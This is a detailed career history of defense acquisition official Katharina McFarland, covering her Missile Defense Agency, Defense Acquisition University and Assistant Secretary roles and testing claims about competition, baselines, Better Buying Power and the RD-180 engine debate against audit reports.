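# Katharina McFarland's career in US defense acquisition

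## How the Pentagon buys weapons, and McFarland's path into the work

Katharina McFarland, who also goes by Katrina, is an engineer who spent most of the period from 1986 to 2017 buying equipment for the US military. She began in the Marine Corps, moved to the Missile Defense Agency and then ran the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers. In 2012 she became the first Senate-confirmed Assistant Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, the official who advises the Secretary of Defense on acquisition across the department. For part of 2016 she was also the Army's acting acquisition chief. Since leaving government she has sat on company boards and public advisory bodies, including the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created as a temporary body and which operated from 2018 to 2021.

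Defense acquisition is the process by which the US military develops, buys and supports weapons, equipment and services. At McFarland's nomination hearing, Senator Carl Levin, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, put the spending at roughly $400 billion a year, on everything from ships to food services (*Hearing to Consider the Nominations*, 2012). The committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Richard O’Malley*, a written examination of the nominee for deputy to the Pentagon's chief buyer, puts the figure at more than $500 billion by 2026, an increase that inflation alone could explain.

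### One radar, from need to production

Suppose the Marine Corps needs a truck-towed radar that can detect low-flying cruise missiles. The radar and its figures are invented, but an ordinary large program follows the same steps.

The military departments (the Army, the Air Force, and the Navy, which includes the Marine Corps) are responsible for equipping forces. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Questions for Heidi Shyu* (2012), senators credited the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 with making that responsibility clear. The Marine Corps states how far the radar must see, how small a target it must detect, and how quickly a crew must set it up. Analysts then compare ways of meeting those needs, since upgrading an old radar or buying an ally's may cost less than developing a new one.

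If a new radar wins, it gets a program manager, the official who runs that one program and answers for its cost, schedule and performance. The manager plans the work, supervises the contractors and brings the program to a series of milestones, where a more senior official decides whether it may continue. Milestone A releases money to prove the risky technology, often with rival firms building prototypes. Milestone B, the major commitment, opens full engineering development. The senior official also approves the program baseline, which sets the cost, schedule and performance targets used to measure the program later. Milestone C allows a first small production run. Before full-rate production begins, troops try the radar in field conditions, under testers who do not work for the program manager.

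Which senior official decides depends on the program's size and the year. In 2012 the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, the Pentagon's chief buyer, decided for many of the largest programs. Others fell to the service acquisition executive, the civilian in charge of a military department's own programs (called the Army Acquisition Executive in the Army), or to someone further down. Congress has since returned authority over programs to the services through laws for fiscal years 2016 and 2017, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Kevin Fahey* (2018). By 2026 the service executives were making the milestone decisions for most programs.

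Say the baseline for the radar is 100 sets for $2 billion, or $20 million each. If the same 100 sets end up costing $3 billion, the program has a cost overrun of 50 percent. If the Marines instead decide to buy 150 sets for $3 billion, the total grows by the same amount, but each radar still costs $20 million. Official totals for "cost growth" can include both cases, so a large total does not by itself prove bad management.

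A sole-source contract goes to one supplier without competing bids. Sometimes the government has little choice, because the firm that developed the radar owns the designs and tooling, and a new supplier would need years to catch up. The government then has to negotiate a price without a rival offer for comparison. Competition is much easier to arrange before Milestone B than after it.

### The complaint in 2012, and the law meant to answer it

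Levin told the March 2012 hearing that too many programs were hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars over budget. John McCain, the committee's senior Republican, cited the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, as reporting that the cost of major programs had risen by $135 billion since 2008. He added that about a third of major programs over the previous fifteen years had overrun their original projections by as much as 50 percent.

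McCain's "as much as" marks the top of a range, so he was not saying that a third of all programs had overrun by half. He also did not say how much of the $135 billion came from larger orders. The Army's record was harder to excuse. Levin cited the Decker-Wagner report, a 2011 review of Army acquisition, which found that since 2004 the Army had spent more than $3 billion a year, over a third of its budget for developing major weapons, on programs it later canceled. McFarland took charge of the Army's programs four years after that hearing.

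Levin and McCain had already written a remedy, the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009. Levin listed its targets as poorly planned programs, inadequate acquisition planning, weak contract oversight and "excessive concurrency". Concurrency means starting production before development is finished. In the radar's case, the factory might have delivered thirty sets before testers found that the antenna overheated, and the government would then pay to rebuild them all. To catch such problems early, the act gave the department's independent cost estimators a Senate-confirmed director, called for competing prototypes before full development, and made cancellation the default for a program whose costs had passed a critical threshold.

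In March 2012 the act was less than three years old, and major programs commonly take a decade or more, so much of the growth McCain described came from programs that had passed their early reviews under the old rules. The senators had reason to be impatient, but his figures were a poor measure of whether the law worked.

McFarland's post came from a different statute, section 906(b) of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2010, which became law on 28 October 2009. It made the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Acquisition the principal adviser on acquisition to both the Secretary and the Under Secretary, according to the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026). Levin said the post's purpose was to assist the Under Secretary, who was also responsible for technology and logistics. The same law replaced an older deputy post for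 acquisition and technology with a principal deputy for the Under Secretary's entire portfolio. The assistant secretary's post was probably created because the deputy's wider role meant someone else had to concentrate on acquisition alone.

The post carried considerable influence but less command authority. An adviser could press for better baselines or more competition, but program managers still reported up through their own services. This matters when judging how far McFarland was responsible for any later savings or failures.

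### The top offices in 2026

The Under Secretary's office that McFarland served no longer exists. The authorization act for fiscal year 2017 split it in two, fully effective in February 2018. One Under Secretary now handles acquisition and sustainment (buying weapons and maintaining them), and another handles research and engineering. In July 2026 Michael Duffey held the first post and Emil Michael the second. The post of Assistant Secretary for Acquisition still exists under Duffey, and James Ruocco has been performing its duties since January 2025 without Senate confirmation. All of them may use titles ending in "of War", because an executive order of September 2025 authorized "Department of War" as a secondary name, though the statutory name is still the Department of Defense.

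The authorization act for fiscal year 2026 required portfolio acquisition executives, a newer layer between the program manager and the service acquisition executive. Each has authority over the plans, budgets and execution of a group of related programs. In written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, O'Malley wrote that the Under Secretary sets policy for the whole department and oversees major joint programs, while the services carry the programs out.

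### An engineer in the Marine Corps and in Ottawa

McFarland came to this system as an engineer. She holds a Bachelor of Science from Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, "with accreditations in Materials, Electronics and Civil Engineering", according to *Katharina McFarland*, a profile from SAIC, the government contractor whose board she joined in 2019. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Katrina G. McFarland* (a Defense Department text) and the Potomac Officers Club's *Katrina McFarland* add mechanical engineering and tie all four accreditations to her first government job instead of her degree. She most likely earned one science degree, then four professional accreditations. Her doctorate in engineering, from Cranfield University in Britain, is honorary.

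She started that first job, as a general engineer at Headquarters Marine Corps, in 1986. In 1990 Canada's Department of National Defence hired her in Ottawa, where she carried out the duties of head of electronics procurement. She returned to the Marine Corps in 1992 to work at Marine Corps Systems Command, which buys the Corps's equipment, and stayed until February 2005.

Her programs there formed a single chain of work, which the invented radar again illustrates. A radar sends out a radio pulse and times the echo. The pulse travels at the speed of light, so an echo from an aircraft 150 kilometers away comes back in one thousandth of a second, and repeated echoes give the target's course and speed. A radar on the ground can't detect a low-flying cruise missile until it is quite close, because the curve of the earth hides it. At 900 kilometers an hour, the missile covers the last 30 kilometers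 in two minutes.

In those two minutes a crew has to work out whether the object is hostile, pick a weapon, get permission and fire. Command and control consists of the displays, software, radios and data links that commanders use to see what is happening and give orders. McFarland's portfolio also included "combat ID", which covers ways of telling friend from enemy. Air defense connects all of this to missiles or guns. She was also responsible for the Marine Corps's part in Cooperative Engagement Capability, a Navy system that merges radar measurements from many ships, aircraft and ground units into one shared track. This lets one unit fire at a target that only another unit's radar can see.

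Such systems are hard to buy because each program depends on others. A radar can meet every target in its baseline and still be of little use if the command software cannot read its data or arrives three years late. Someone has to coordinate several schedules and several contractors' designs. McFarland did roughly that in her last post at the command, as Director of Battle Management and Air Defense Systems. Federal News Network's *McFarland is new DAU president* also reports that she was a program manager for the command's Acquisition Center of Excellence, but gives no dates.

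The biography held by the U.S. House of Representatives lists McFarland's responsibilities and mentions awards for integrating command-and-control and missile defense systems, but it gives no budgets, schedules or test results to show how well the programs did under her. The Potomac Officers Club adds that she won a Navy Department award as civilian tester of the year and earned top-level Defense Department certification in program management, engineering and testing. These credentials are decent evidence of broad technical training, but they don't show whether the radars arrived on time.

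### Later posts and their dates

Published accounts of McFarland's next jobs disagree in several places. *Katrina G. McFarland*, a copy of Wikipedia's article, calls her director of the Missile Defense Agency, but she was its director *for acquisition* and advised the director. SAIC dates the start of her presidency of the Defense Acquisition University to November 2010. December is better supported, because Inside Defense quoted a memo of 6 December that describes her duties there in the future tense, and Chief Learning Officer (2012) also gives December.

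Sources give 2015, 2016 or January 2017 as the end of her Defense post. The Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office lists 20 January 2017, which fits SAIC's statement that she retired in 2017 as Assistant Secretary. The earlier dates probably come from her move to the Army in February 2016, which the Potomac Officers Club describes as though she had left the Defense post. The Historical Office explains that an official who takes an acting job often has to keep the Senate-confirmed one. McFarland kept hers. The end date of the Army job is less certain. The Wikipedia copy gives 1 November 2016, while NASA's *Katharina McFarland* says the job continued into 2017.

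- **May 2006 to November 2010:** director for acquisition, Missile Defense Agency.
- **December 2010 to May 2012:** president, Defense Acquisition University.
- **1 October 2011 to 24 May 2012:** acting Assistant Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, while still president of the university.
- **24 May 2012 to 20 January 2017:** Assistant Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, after the Senate confirmed her without objection in a large batch of nominees, as the Congressional Record's *Executive Calendar* (2012) shows.
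- **1 February 2016 to November 2016 or early 2017:** acting Assistant Secretary of the Army for Acquisition, Logistics and Technology, and so Army Acquisition Executive.
- **2017 to 2019:** director, Engility Holdings.
- **Between 2018 and 2021:** commissioner, NSCAI.
- **From 2019:** director, SAIC.
- **By April 2021:** chair of the National Academies' board on Army research and development, and president of the consulting firm Blue Oryx, according to NDIA's *Katrina McFarland*.
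- **Undated:** vice chair of the Army Science Board and member of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel.

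## Competition, program baselines and the training of buyers, 2006 to 2012

McFarland became director for acquisition at the Missile Defense Agency in May 2006, when the agency was four years old. It ran nearly everything it bought as one program, the Ballistic Missile Defense System, which cost $7 billion to $9.5 billion a year. That made the system the Pentagon's largest single acquisition program, according to GAO's *Missile Defense Transition Provides Opportunity to Strengthen Acquisition Approach* (2010).

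A single program made technical sense because, as with the Marine Corps's air defenses, no part of the system is much use without the others. Satellites first detect the hot plume of a long-range missile's launch, then radars track the objects that separate from the missile. An interceptor rocket releases a "kill vehicle", which steers itself into the warhead at a combined speed of about ten kilometers a second.

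The trouble with cost and schedule came from a 2002 decision by the Secretary of Defense to let the agency defer the department's normal acquisition process, because the President wanted a first set of defenses in place from 2004. Since the missile defense system had never formally entered that process, it didn't need an approved baseline before full engineering development or an independent cost estimate. The agency fielded its first defenses quickly, but outsiders had very little to measure it against.

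The agency also kept changing how it divided its work. Until 2007 it planned in two-year "blocks". In December 2007 it switched to five blocks, each aimed at a particular kind of threat, and in June 2009 its director dropped blocks entirely. After each change, auditors struggled to match the new budgets and tasks with the old ones. In March 2009 GAO reported that, for the sixth year, it could not compare the agency's actual costs with a baseline for either total or unit costs. McFarland was the senior acquisition adviser through both changes, though the exemption predated her appointment and the director made the final decisions.

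### The $37 billion claim

The Defense Department's biography of McFarland, held by the U.S. House of Representatives, credits her advice with opening more than $37 billion of sole-source work to competition. That figure is the largest associated with her career and probably overstates what happened.

The same figure appears in Government Executive's *Defense official wants fewer sole-source contracts* (2010), but with a different meaning. In August 2010 Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, the agency's director, told reporters that the agency was reviewing $37 billion in programs to decide whether to seek bids. He had no savings target. Malenic's *MDA Seeking Savings Through Competition* reported that O'Reilly was also considering moving some contracts from cost-plus terms, where the government repays the contractor's costs and adds a fee, to fixed prices, a change that doesn't require competition.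 The $37 billion was therefore the value of work the agency might open to bids, not a sum saved, and some of that work may never have gone to competition. McFarland's later Army biography, reproduced by the Potomac Officers Club, keeps much of the surrounding text but omits the claim.

The best evidence for the claim is the contract for Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the interceptors in Alaska and California meant to destroy long-range warheads in space. Boeing had held this work without competition since 1998 (Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, 2012). The Missile Defense Agency issued its final request for proposals on 2 December 2010 (Lockheed Martin, 2010). Lockheed Martin teamed with Raytheon to bid against Boeing and its partner, Northrop Grumman. The award slipped to late 2011 (Missile Defense Agency, *GMD Development and Sustainment Contract Evaluation to Continue*, 2011). Boeing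 won on 30 December 2011 with a price of $3,475,974,064, including options (SAM Daily, 2012).

O'Reilly later told a Senate panel that competition had brought the contract in at $1 billion below the independent government estimate, Defense Daily reported. That would put the estimate at about $4.5 billion and the reduction at about 22 percent. An earlier forecast partly supports his claim. In August 2010 the Pentagon expected to pay about $600 million a year, and the seven-year, $3.48 billion contract averages roughly $500 million a year. But both comparisons set a winning bid against a forecast, and a contractor can bid low and go over budget later. O'Reilly also had an interest in the competition looking like a success.

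This contract accounts for just over 9 percent of the $37 billion. O'Reilly named two other candidates for competition, a new ship-launched interceptor called the Standard Missile-3 Block IIB and a set of tracking satellites. The agency awarded three early design contracts for the interceptor in April 2011, but approval to begin developing the satellites' technology was delayed until late fiscal 2012, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2012).

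The agency retreated from competition in one area, the target missiles it shoots at in tests. In 2009 it had planned to hold separate contests for them. It canceled the contest for medium-range targets because the bids were higher than expected, then dropped a draft request for intercontinental ones. Meanwhile it told the existing prime contractor to start building five air-launched targets, with a price ceiling of $496 million, before the two sides had agreed on a price. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2011) criticized this arrangement because a contractor has little reason to control costs while the government is repaying nearly all of them. Agency officials replied that they needed the targets to keep to the test schedule after a target failure, and that the order was unrelated to the canceled contest.

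It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to McFarland. The agency prepared the midcourse competition while she was its acquisition director, and she advised O'Reilly on contracting. But she was leaving for her next job when the request for proposals came out, and the award came a year later. O'Reilly made the decisions and argued for competition to the press and the Senate.

### Support work for small firms

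According to the same biography, McFarland centralized the purchase of "knowledge-based services" so that small businesses could compete for almost half of them. For these services, contractors supply engineers, analysts, cost estimators and office staff to work alongside the agency's own employees.

The Missile Defense Agency had been buying engineering and support services through many separate contracts. Carter (2010), in *Missile Defense Agency Engineering and Support Services (MiDAESS) Update*, counted 181 different contract numbers, some of them on contracts run by the Army, Navy and Air Force, which charged fees for managing them. Labor rates and overheads differed from one contract to the next. The MiDAESS program, set up in October 2007, was meant to replace more than 200 contracts with about 40.

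It split the work into eleven competitions and reserved five of them, or 45 percent, for small firms, which is probably where "almost half" comes from. If so, the figure is a share of the number of competitions, not of their dollar value. One reserved competition covered specialist engineering and another safety and quality, but the competitions open to large firms included systems engineering, weapons and security, and these may have been worth far more.

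Five small firms won places on the engineering contract. AFCEA's *Missile Defense Agency Awards Five Small Business Contracts* gives each firm a ceiling of about $861 million, while Defense Industry Daily's *US Missile Defense* describes a single five-year contract worth $861.1 million, with all five firms competing for each task. Either way, adding five ceilings together would greatly exaggerate the available work, because a ceiling is the most that the agency may order. Defense Industry Daily reported that three more small firms won quality and safety work with ceilings of $209.6 million each.

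The biography adds that the change reduced procurement costs. Carter's briefing lists lower overheads and fewer outside fees as aims, but in May 2010 the agency was still awarding the contracts, so it had no savings to report. The policy was still in place in 2015, when the agency planned to reserve about two-thirds of the 31 contract actions in the successor program for small firms, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *Office of Small Business Programs Quarterly Newsletter* (2015).

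### The Baseline Execution Review

Both official biographies credit McFarland with establishing the Baseline Execution Review, a regular meeting at which the agency's director checked each project against six measures:

- **Schedule:** whether the project is reaching its milestones on time.
- **Cost:** what the work has cost so far and what the whole is likely to cost (the agency's "resource" baseline).
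- **Performance:** whether the equipment does what its designers promised (the "technical" baseline).
- **Contracting:** whether the contracts in force match the plan.
- **Test:** whether the planned tests have taken place and produced the data they were for.
- **Operational delivery:** whether usable equipment is reaching the forces (the "operational" baseline).

According to GAO, the agency already tracked all six baselines by early 2010 but said they came from separate processes that did not fit together. Bringing them into one review was a sensible answer. The reviews were quarterly by August 2011, according to *Earned Value Management (EVM) Update* (Melton, 2011).

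Melton ran the agency's earned value work, which supplied much of the cost and schedule evidence. Earned value management compares the planned value of the work due by a given date, the planned value of the work finished, and the money spent. Subtracting the money spent from the value of the finished work gives the cost variance, and subtracting the value of the work due gives the schedule variance. A sample chart in Melton's briefing shows a $5.5 billion contract only $7.8 million behind schedule but $287.1 million over cost, with a projected final overrun of about $330 million.

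Cost and schedule figures are not enough to judge a program, as an invented example shows. Suppose an interceptor program plans to finish $150 million of work by the end of September, including an $8 million flight test in June. The target missile fails to launch, and the test moves to the following March. By the end of September the program has finished $142 million of work and spent $140 million. It is $2 million under its cost target for that work and only about 5 percent behind schedule, so it looks healthy on both measures even though the flight test has not happened.

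But the factory has a contract for ten interceptors and has already built six, and nobody knows whether they can hit a warhead. If the March test exposes a faulty guidance unit that costs $3 million to replace, repairs will cost $18 million for six interceptors or $30 million for all ten. A director who sees the test, contract and delivery charts together in September has a good reason to slow production, which the cost chart alone would not show.

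Something similar happened on a much larger scale with the midcourse interceptors. A new version of the kill vehicle failed its first intercept test in January 2010, but the agency kept accepting interceptors that carried it. O'Reilly stopped deliveries only after a second failure in December 2010, when the agency had already accepted twelve. Investigators concluded that the design did not work as intended, and the cost of flight tests to confirm the new version's capability rose from $236 million to about $1 billion, GAO reported in 2012. The review could bring a failed test to the director's attention, but it could not make him stop production. The pressure to field equipment before testing it dated back to the 2002 order.

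### What the auditors found

GAO's reports are the fullest outside account of the agency's baselines in McFarland's time. According to them, the agency improved a good deal in 2010, from a very low starting point.

The report of February 2010 was mostly critical. The agency had not produced the baselines it had promised for total acquisition costs, so GAO could not assess those costs for the seventh year. The agency had published some unit costs for the first time, but these excluded development costs. In July 2010 GAO added that it could not rely on the earned value data for the midcourse and target programs because the underlying baselines were unstable. Those two contracts made up half of the contract costs under review.

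In June 2010 the agency gave Congress its first detailed baselines. In March 2011 GAO called this real progress and urged the agency to keep the new structure for several years, since constant change had been much of the problem. But GAO also found problems with the cost estimates behind all twelve baselines it checked. Six estimates did not match the figures the agency had given Congress. The other six lacked the evidence needed for a reliable estimate, and none had been checked against an independent one.

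The agency's baseline for short-range targets left out more than $400 million already spent, so it covered less than 43 percent of the estimated total. The agency also did not report that the unit cost of a midcourse interceptor had risen from $62 million to $71 million in a year. Officials said they regarded the 2010 figures as the first true baselines, so there were no earlier ones to compare them with. That is hard to accept, because the agency had used the term "unit cost baselines" in its 2009 report and promised there to report changes.

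GAO also tried to examine the Baseline Execution Reviews, which McFarland's biographies present as an achievement, but the agency did not provide the supporting documents until February 2011, at the end of the audit. The reviews therefore went without an outside check that year.

The Defense Department agreed with seven of the ten recommendations in the 2011 report and partly agreed with the other three. It argued that each target is a one-off built largely from old missile parts, so counting all past spending would distort the price. It rejected budgeting for spare targets and extra time as too expensive. It also sent GAO a list of 35 "factual errors". GAO corrected ten, classed seven as differences of opinion and six as the department's own mistakes, and said the remaining twelve lacked evidence or concerned material that had arrived too late to check.

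Progress was slow after McFarland left. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense System Accountability Report for 2012* (2012) explained that budget reductions and delays had led the agency to defer new baselines for several upgrades, including one to the midcourse system. The agency's *BMDS BAR* (2013) adopted several of GAO's suggestions and described the costs its baselines excluded. GAO still judged in 2013 that the baselines, though much clearer, were not useful for gauging progress, partly because they omitted what the military services would pay to operate the equipment.

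### The Defense Acquisition University

Several of these failings involve skills that people can learn, such as documenting a cost estimate well enough for a stranger to check it. In December 2010 McFarland became president of the Defense Acquisition University, which teaches these skills. She succeeded Frank Anderson, who had retired in May.

The university trains the people who work on defense acquisition: program managers, contracting officers, engineers, testers, logistics staff and those who write the military's requirements. Frank Kendall, then deputy to the Pentagon's chief buyer, put that workforce at 147,000 in a December 2010 memo that Inside Defense quoted. McFarland's official biography gives a figure of more than 150,000. Both figures cover everyone the university serves, rather than the number of students in any one year.

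Kendall asked McFarland to build on the university's reputation and to oversee new courses that would help staff carry out Better Buying Power, the cost-control initiative the Pentagon had launched that year. According to the biography, she expanded the curriculum and adapted it to Better Buying Power and to recent defense authorization acts. The biography also mentions practitioner training, career management and other services for the workforce. It names no courses, so it gives little idea of how contracting officers' training changed between 2010 and 2012.

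It also offers no measure of results. The size of the workforce indicates the university's reach, but it would be more useful to know whether trained buyers got better prices or ran fewer programs over budget. A researcher would have to compare similar contracts handled by people with and without a given course, which is difficult when many of the jobs require training. This is even harder for McFarland's tenure, because she was president for only about eighteen months and held a second post for nearly half of that time. A program manager who took a new course in 2011 might not have reached a production decision for years, by which time Better Buying Power had also changed the rules.

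The university was later renamed the Warfighting Acquisition University under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's Acquisition Transformation Strategy, according to Defense Acquisition Magazine's *What's New at DAU* (2026). MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Overhaul of DOD Acquisition Systems* reports that Hegseth wants it to instill a "transformative and warrior mindset" in buyers.

Its basic job is much the same. It trains military and civilian staff, along with contractors, and serves the whole department, while each military service keeps its own schools, according to the U.S. Army's *Acquisition Leaders Highlight Workforce Transformation at NPS Symposium*. The teaching also looks less military than the name suggests. Two credentials it introduced in late 2025 cover checking the quality of contractors' work and managing a software pipeline with built-in security checks, according to the Systems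 Engineering & Architecture Office's *New Credentials Deployed Under ETM Functional Area* (2025).

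## Cost control and faster fielding as assistant secretary, 2012 to 2016

McFarland was still president of the Defense Acquisition University when she testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 29 March 2012. She told the senators that her father had always looked for ways to stretch a dollar. She said the department needed a better trained workforce, a more efficient process that "focuses on content and product", and a way to measure how well government and industry were performing. Better Buying Power, the initiative she had been teaching at the university and went on to promote from the Pentagon, included all three.

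### How Better Buying Power worked

Better Buying Power was a set of management instructions from the Under Secretary, not a law. The Department of Defense's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System* (2016) lists dozens of measures across the three versions of Better Buying Power. The first version dealt mainly with cost, the second added workforce quality, and the third kept both and emphasized innovation more. Three of the measures show how the program was meant to save money.

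The best known was "should cost". A program's budget normally comes from an independent estimate that allows for costs to grow as they have in the past. A manager who stays within that budget has no particular reason to spend less. Under should cost, the manager had to look for specific savings and set a lower target. Suppose the estimate for the invented radar is $20 million a set. If the manager finds that the factory could save $1.5 million a set by ordering parts in larger lots, the target becomes $18.5 million, and meeting it on 100 sets frees $150 million.

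Under affordability caps, leaders decided early how much they could afford to spend on buying and running a system. If the design seemed likely to exceed the cap, the manager had to give up some performance.

The third tool was the incentive contract. The first version of Better Buying Power suggested that the government and the contractor split savings and overruns equally, with the government's payment capped at 120 percent of the target cost. Suppose a firm agrees to build the first radars for a target cost of $100 million plus $10 million in profit. If the work costs $90 million, the firm's profit rises to $15 million and the government pays $105 million instead of $110 million. If the work costs $110 million, the profit falls to $5 million. The firm pays all costs above $120 million.

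Frank Kendall, who became Under Secretary in 2012, led the initiative. In published accounts, McFarland mostly explains it and asks industry for comments. Defense Daily reported that she told one conference the department was reviewing its own "unproductive processes and bureaucracy" to see how they hindered contractors. It's hard to tell which measures, if any, she designed.

She was most specific about the workforce. Garamone (2013), in *People at Center of Defense Acquisition Process, Official Says*, reported her view that cuts in the 1990s had done lasting damage. The agency that oversees contractors at their plants had shrunk from 26,000 people to fewer than 10,000, and supervisors no longer had to train junior staff. During the wars that followed, money was plentiful and the priority was getting equipment to the troops quickly. She compared new managers to learner drivers sent onto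 the highway in a Maserati. She said they needed experienced people beside them and some room to fail, and that "no checklist mentality" could replace these.

Contractors complained that the dozens of initiatives had turned into something like a checklist. They said contracting officers had taken the emphasis on cost as an instruction to pick the cheapest bid that met the minimum requirements. Andrew Hunter, once Kendall's chief of staff, replied in Federal News Network's *The legacy of Better Buying Power* that such contests were never in the guidance. The second version of the guidance did mention them, but only to limit their use.

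### What the performance data showed

Measurement, the third need McFarland had named, produced the most visible result. From 2013 the department published an annual volume of data on its own performance. Officials' favorite figure was annual contract cost growth on major programs, which fell from 9.1 percent in fiscal 2011 to 3.5 percent in fiscal 2015, the lowest in 31 years of data. The figure covers development and early production, includes both added work and overruns, and leaves out most full-rate production.

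Budgets were also falling, and managers with less money add less work to their contracts. The Department of Defense tried to separate the two effects with a statistical model, in percentage points:

growth = 4.8 + 0.55 × (average budget over the previous five years, in hundreds of billions of dollars) + 0.25 × (change in that average, in tens of billions) − 0.95 (from fiscal 1990) − 1.87 (from fiscal 2012) − 0.58 × (the gap between actual and predicted growth five years earlier)

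The 0.95 represents the late-1980s reforms, and the 1.87 represents Better Buying Power. In this model, Better Buying Power accounts for about a third of the 5.6-point fall.

Even a third may be too high. The 1.87 figure reflects everything that changed around 2012, including any delayed effect of the 2009 reform act. Only four of the 31 years fall in the Better Buying Power period, and those four share much of their data because each year's figure is a five-year average. The department estimated the effect in three ways, and only one estimate was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

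In 2015, for the first time since 2000, no program had a substantive breach of the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when costs rise far above a program's baseline. There had been eight such breaches in 2009. In June 2016, however, the ground control system for new GPS satellites passed the act's critical threshold.

Development costs looked worse. Weighted by dollars, the median growth in planned development funding over the original baselines rose from 45 percent in the 2014 report to 49 percent in the 2015 report. The department blamed older programs. It also warned that programs started when budgets are tight tend to overrun more later, because firms bid optimistically and officials want low estimates. If so, some overruns from programs started in McFarland's years had yet to appear.

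Competition was the cause most closely linked to her time at the Missile Defense Agency, but the share of contract money awarded competitively fell in fiscal 2015 even though the department had raised its goal. Officials cited foreign sales with a single supplier and long production runs of ships and aircraft that were past the competitive stage. Federal News Network reported that by 2016, less than half of contract spending was awarded through competitions with at least two bidders. Services such as maintenance and computer support got less attention than weapons, even though the Pentagon spent $156 billion on services that year and $119 billion on products.

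Michael Sullivan of GAO, whose office had criticized the missile defense baselines, thought the initiatives had "helped a lot" and credited "should cost" with $21 billion in savings. His view carries more weight than the department's praise for itself. Costs probably came under better control, but there is no sound way to tell how much McFarland contributed.

### The pivot to Asia, 4 March 2014

Better Buying Power was meant to get more out of shrinking budgets. On the day the Pentagon released its fiscal 2015 budget request, McFarland spoke at an Aviation Week conference in Arlington, Virginia, and took a question about the "pivot to Asia", the Obama administration's plan to shift military strength toward the Asia-Pacific. Zenko's *You Might Have Missed* reprinted her answer from Defense News: "Right now, the pivot is being looked at again, because candidly it can't happen."

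She said through a spokeswoman the same day that she had been repeating Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel's point from the week before, that the shift would require the department to "adapt, innovate, and make difficult" decisions about budgets and acquisition. Her clarification ended, "The rebalance to Asia can and will continue."

The South China Morning Post's *US says ‘pivot to Asia’ still on after official’s remark raises doubts* reported that by then a senior Democratic senator had raised the remark at a congressional hearing and the administration was hurrying to restate its commitment. CSBA, a think tank that studies defense budgets, pointed out that the Pentagon's new five-year plan called for $115 billion more than the law allowed.

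That gap makes her first answer easier to understand. If Congress kept to the legal limits, the department would have to give something up, and an official who dealt with equipment budgets every day would know it. But the clarification is hard to accept as a restatement, since "can't happen" and "will continue" are opposites. Because she didn't decide where US forces went, her remark is better evidence of worry about money inside the Pentagon than of a change in Asia policy.

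### The "three nots"

McFarland soon turned the same worry into a broader argument. She gave an early version in October 2014, which Roulo (2014) reported, and a tidier one on 3 February 2015 to an audience of naval researchers and contractors. Cronk (2015), in *Official Shares DoD’s Technology Goals With Industry*, set out what she called "the three nots":

- **Technological superiority is not assured.** Other countries had watched the United States fight with stealth aircraft, satellite navigation and precision weapons since the Gulf War, and had adapted. She thought decades of dominance had made the department complacent.
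- **Research and development is not a variable cost.** A variable cost rises and falls with the quantity bought. An army half the size needs half as many boots, but designing a radar costs much the same whether the army buys fifty or five hundred. Cutting research in step with the size of the force therefore means fewer new designs.
- **Time is not recoverable.** Congress can restore money after a late budget, but it can't give back the year.

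Her main evidence was that funding for the accounts that keep design engineers at work had fallen by nearly 50 percent in five years. The department's 2016 data also show fewer new programs and less development money since the mid-2000s. Neither set of numbers shows how far rivals had caught up, which the first part of her claim depends on. The argument also suited her listeners, who earned their living from research contracts.

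McFarland said the department would meet new threats by improving existing programs instead of starting new ones. That is cheaper and usually quicker, but it gives engineers less of the new design work they need.

### Russian rocket engines, June 2015

On 26 June 2015 McFarland testified to a House Armed Services subcommittee about the Atlas V rocket, where lost time was already a problem. The rocket carried many military satellites and used a Russian engine, the RD-180. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Congress barred the Pentagon from awarding new launch contracts that relied on Russian engines, with limited exceptions.

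McFarland agreed that the Pentagon had to stop using the engine, but she objected to the timing. In her prepared testimony, *Statement of Katharina McFarland* (2015), she explained that the law also required at least two launch vehicles able to put any national security satellite into orbit. United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, supplied both the Atlas V and the Delta IV, but planned to retire the smaller versions of the Delta IV after 2018. SpaceX's Falcon 9 had just won approval for military launches to only four of the eight required orbits. Without the Atlas V, she argued, the Pentagon would trade one sole supplier for another on many launches and have no affordable way to launch some satellites.

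She estimated that building and certifying a launch system with a new engine would take about seven years, which would run well past the 2019 deadline Congress had set for the engine. She asked Congress to allow the use of Russian engines that a contractor had paid for or ordered before February 2014. Meanwhile, the Air Force would develop the technology, share the cost of new engines and then of complete launch systems with private firms, and finally hold competitions for launches.

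Mike Rogers, the subcommittee's chairman, was not persuaded. He said Congress had provided $220 million to start work on an American engine, and he could not see that the plan focused on one. Michael Griffin, a former head of NASA, thought the ban was too abrupt but wanted the government to pay for and own a direct equivalent of the RD-180. He told the U.S. House panel that American engineers had fitted new engines to existing rocket stages many times.

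McFarland replied that no exact replacement existed and that the real choice was about who carried the risk. If the government paid for an engine alone, it could end up with one that no rocket used. Lieutenant General Samuel Greaves, who ran the Air Force's space acquisition center, supported her, saying that companies were unlikely to build a rocket around someone else's engine unless the government also paid for the redesign. Griffin's examples show that changing engines is feasible, but they don't resolve Greaves's objection, because by 2015 the Air Force bought launches as a service and no longer owned the rockets.

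### The Army's Rapid Capabilities Office

McFarland took over Army acquisition in February 2016 and faced the same budget problem there. In an article that September, *Making projection of hard power possible* (2016), she wrote that the Army's research, development and acquisition accounts had become a "bill-payer" for personnel and operations. She also promoted a new Rapid Capabilities Office, a small organization that would deliver selected equipment in one to five years.

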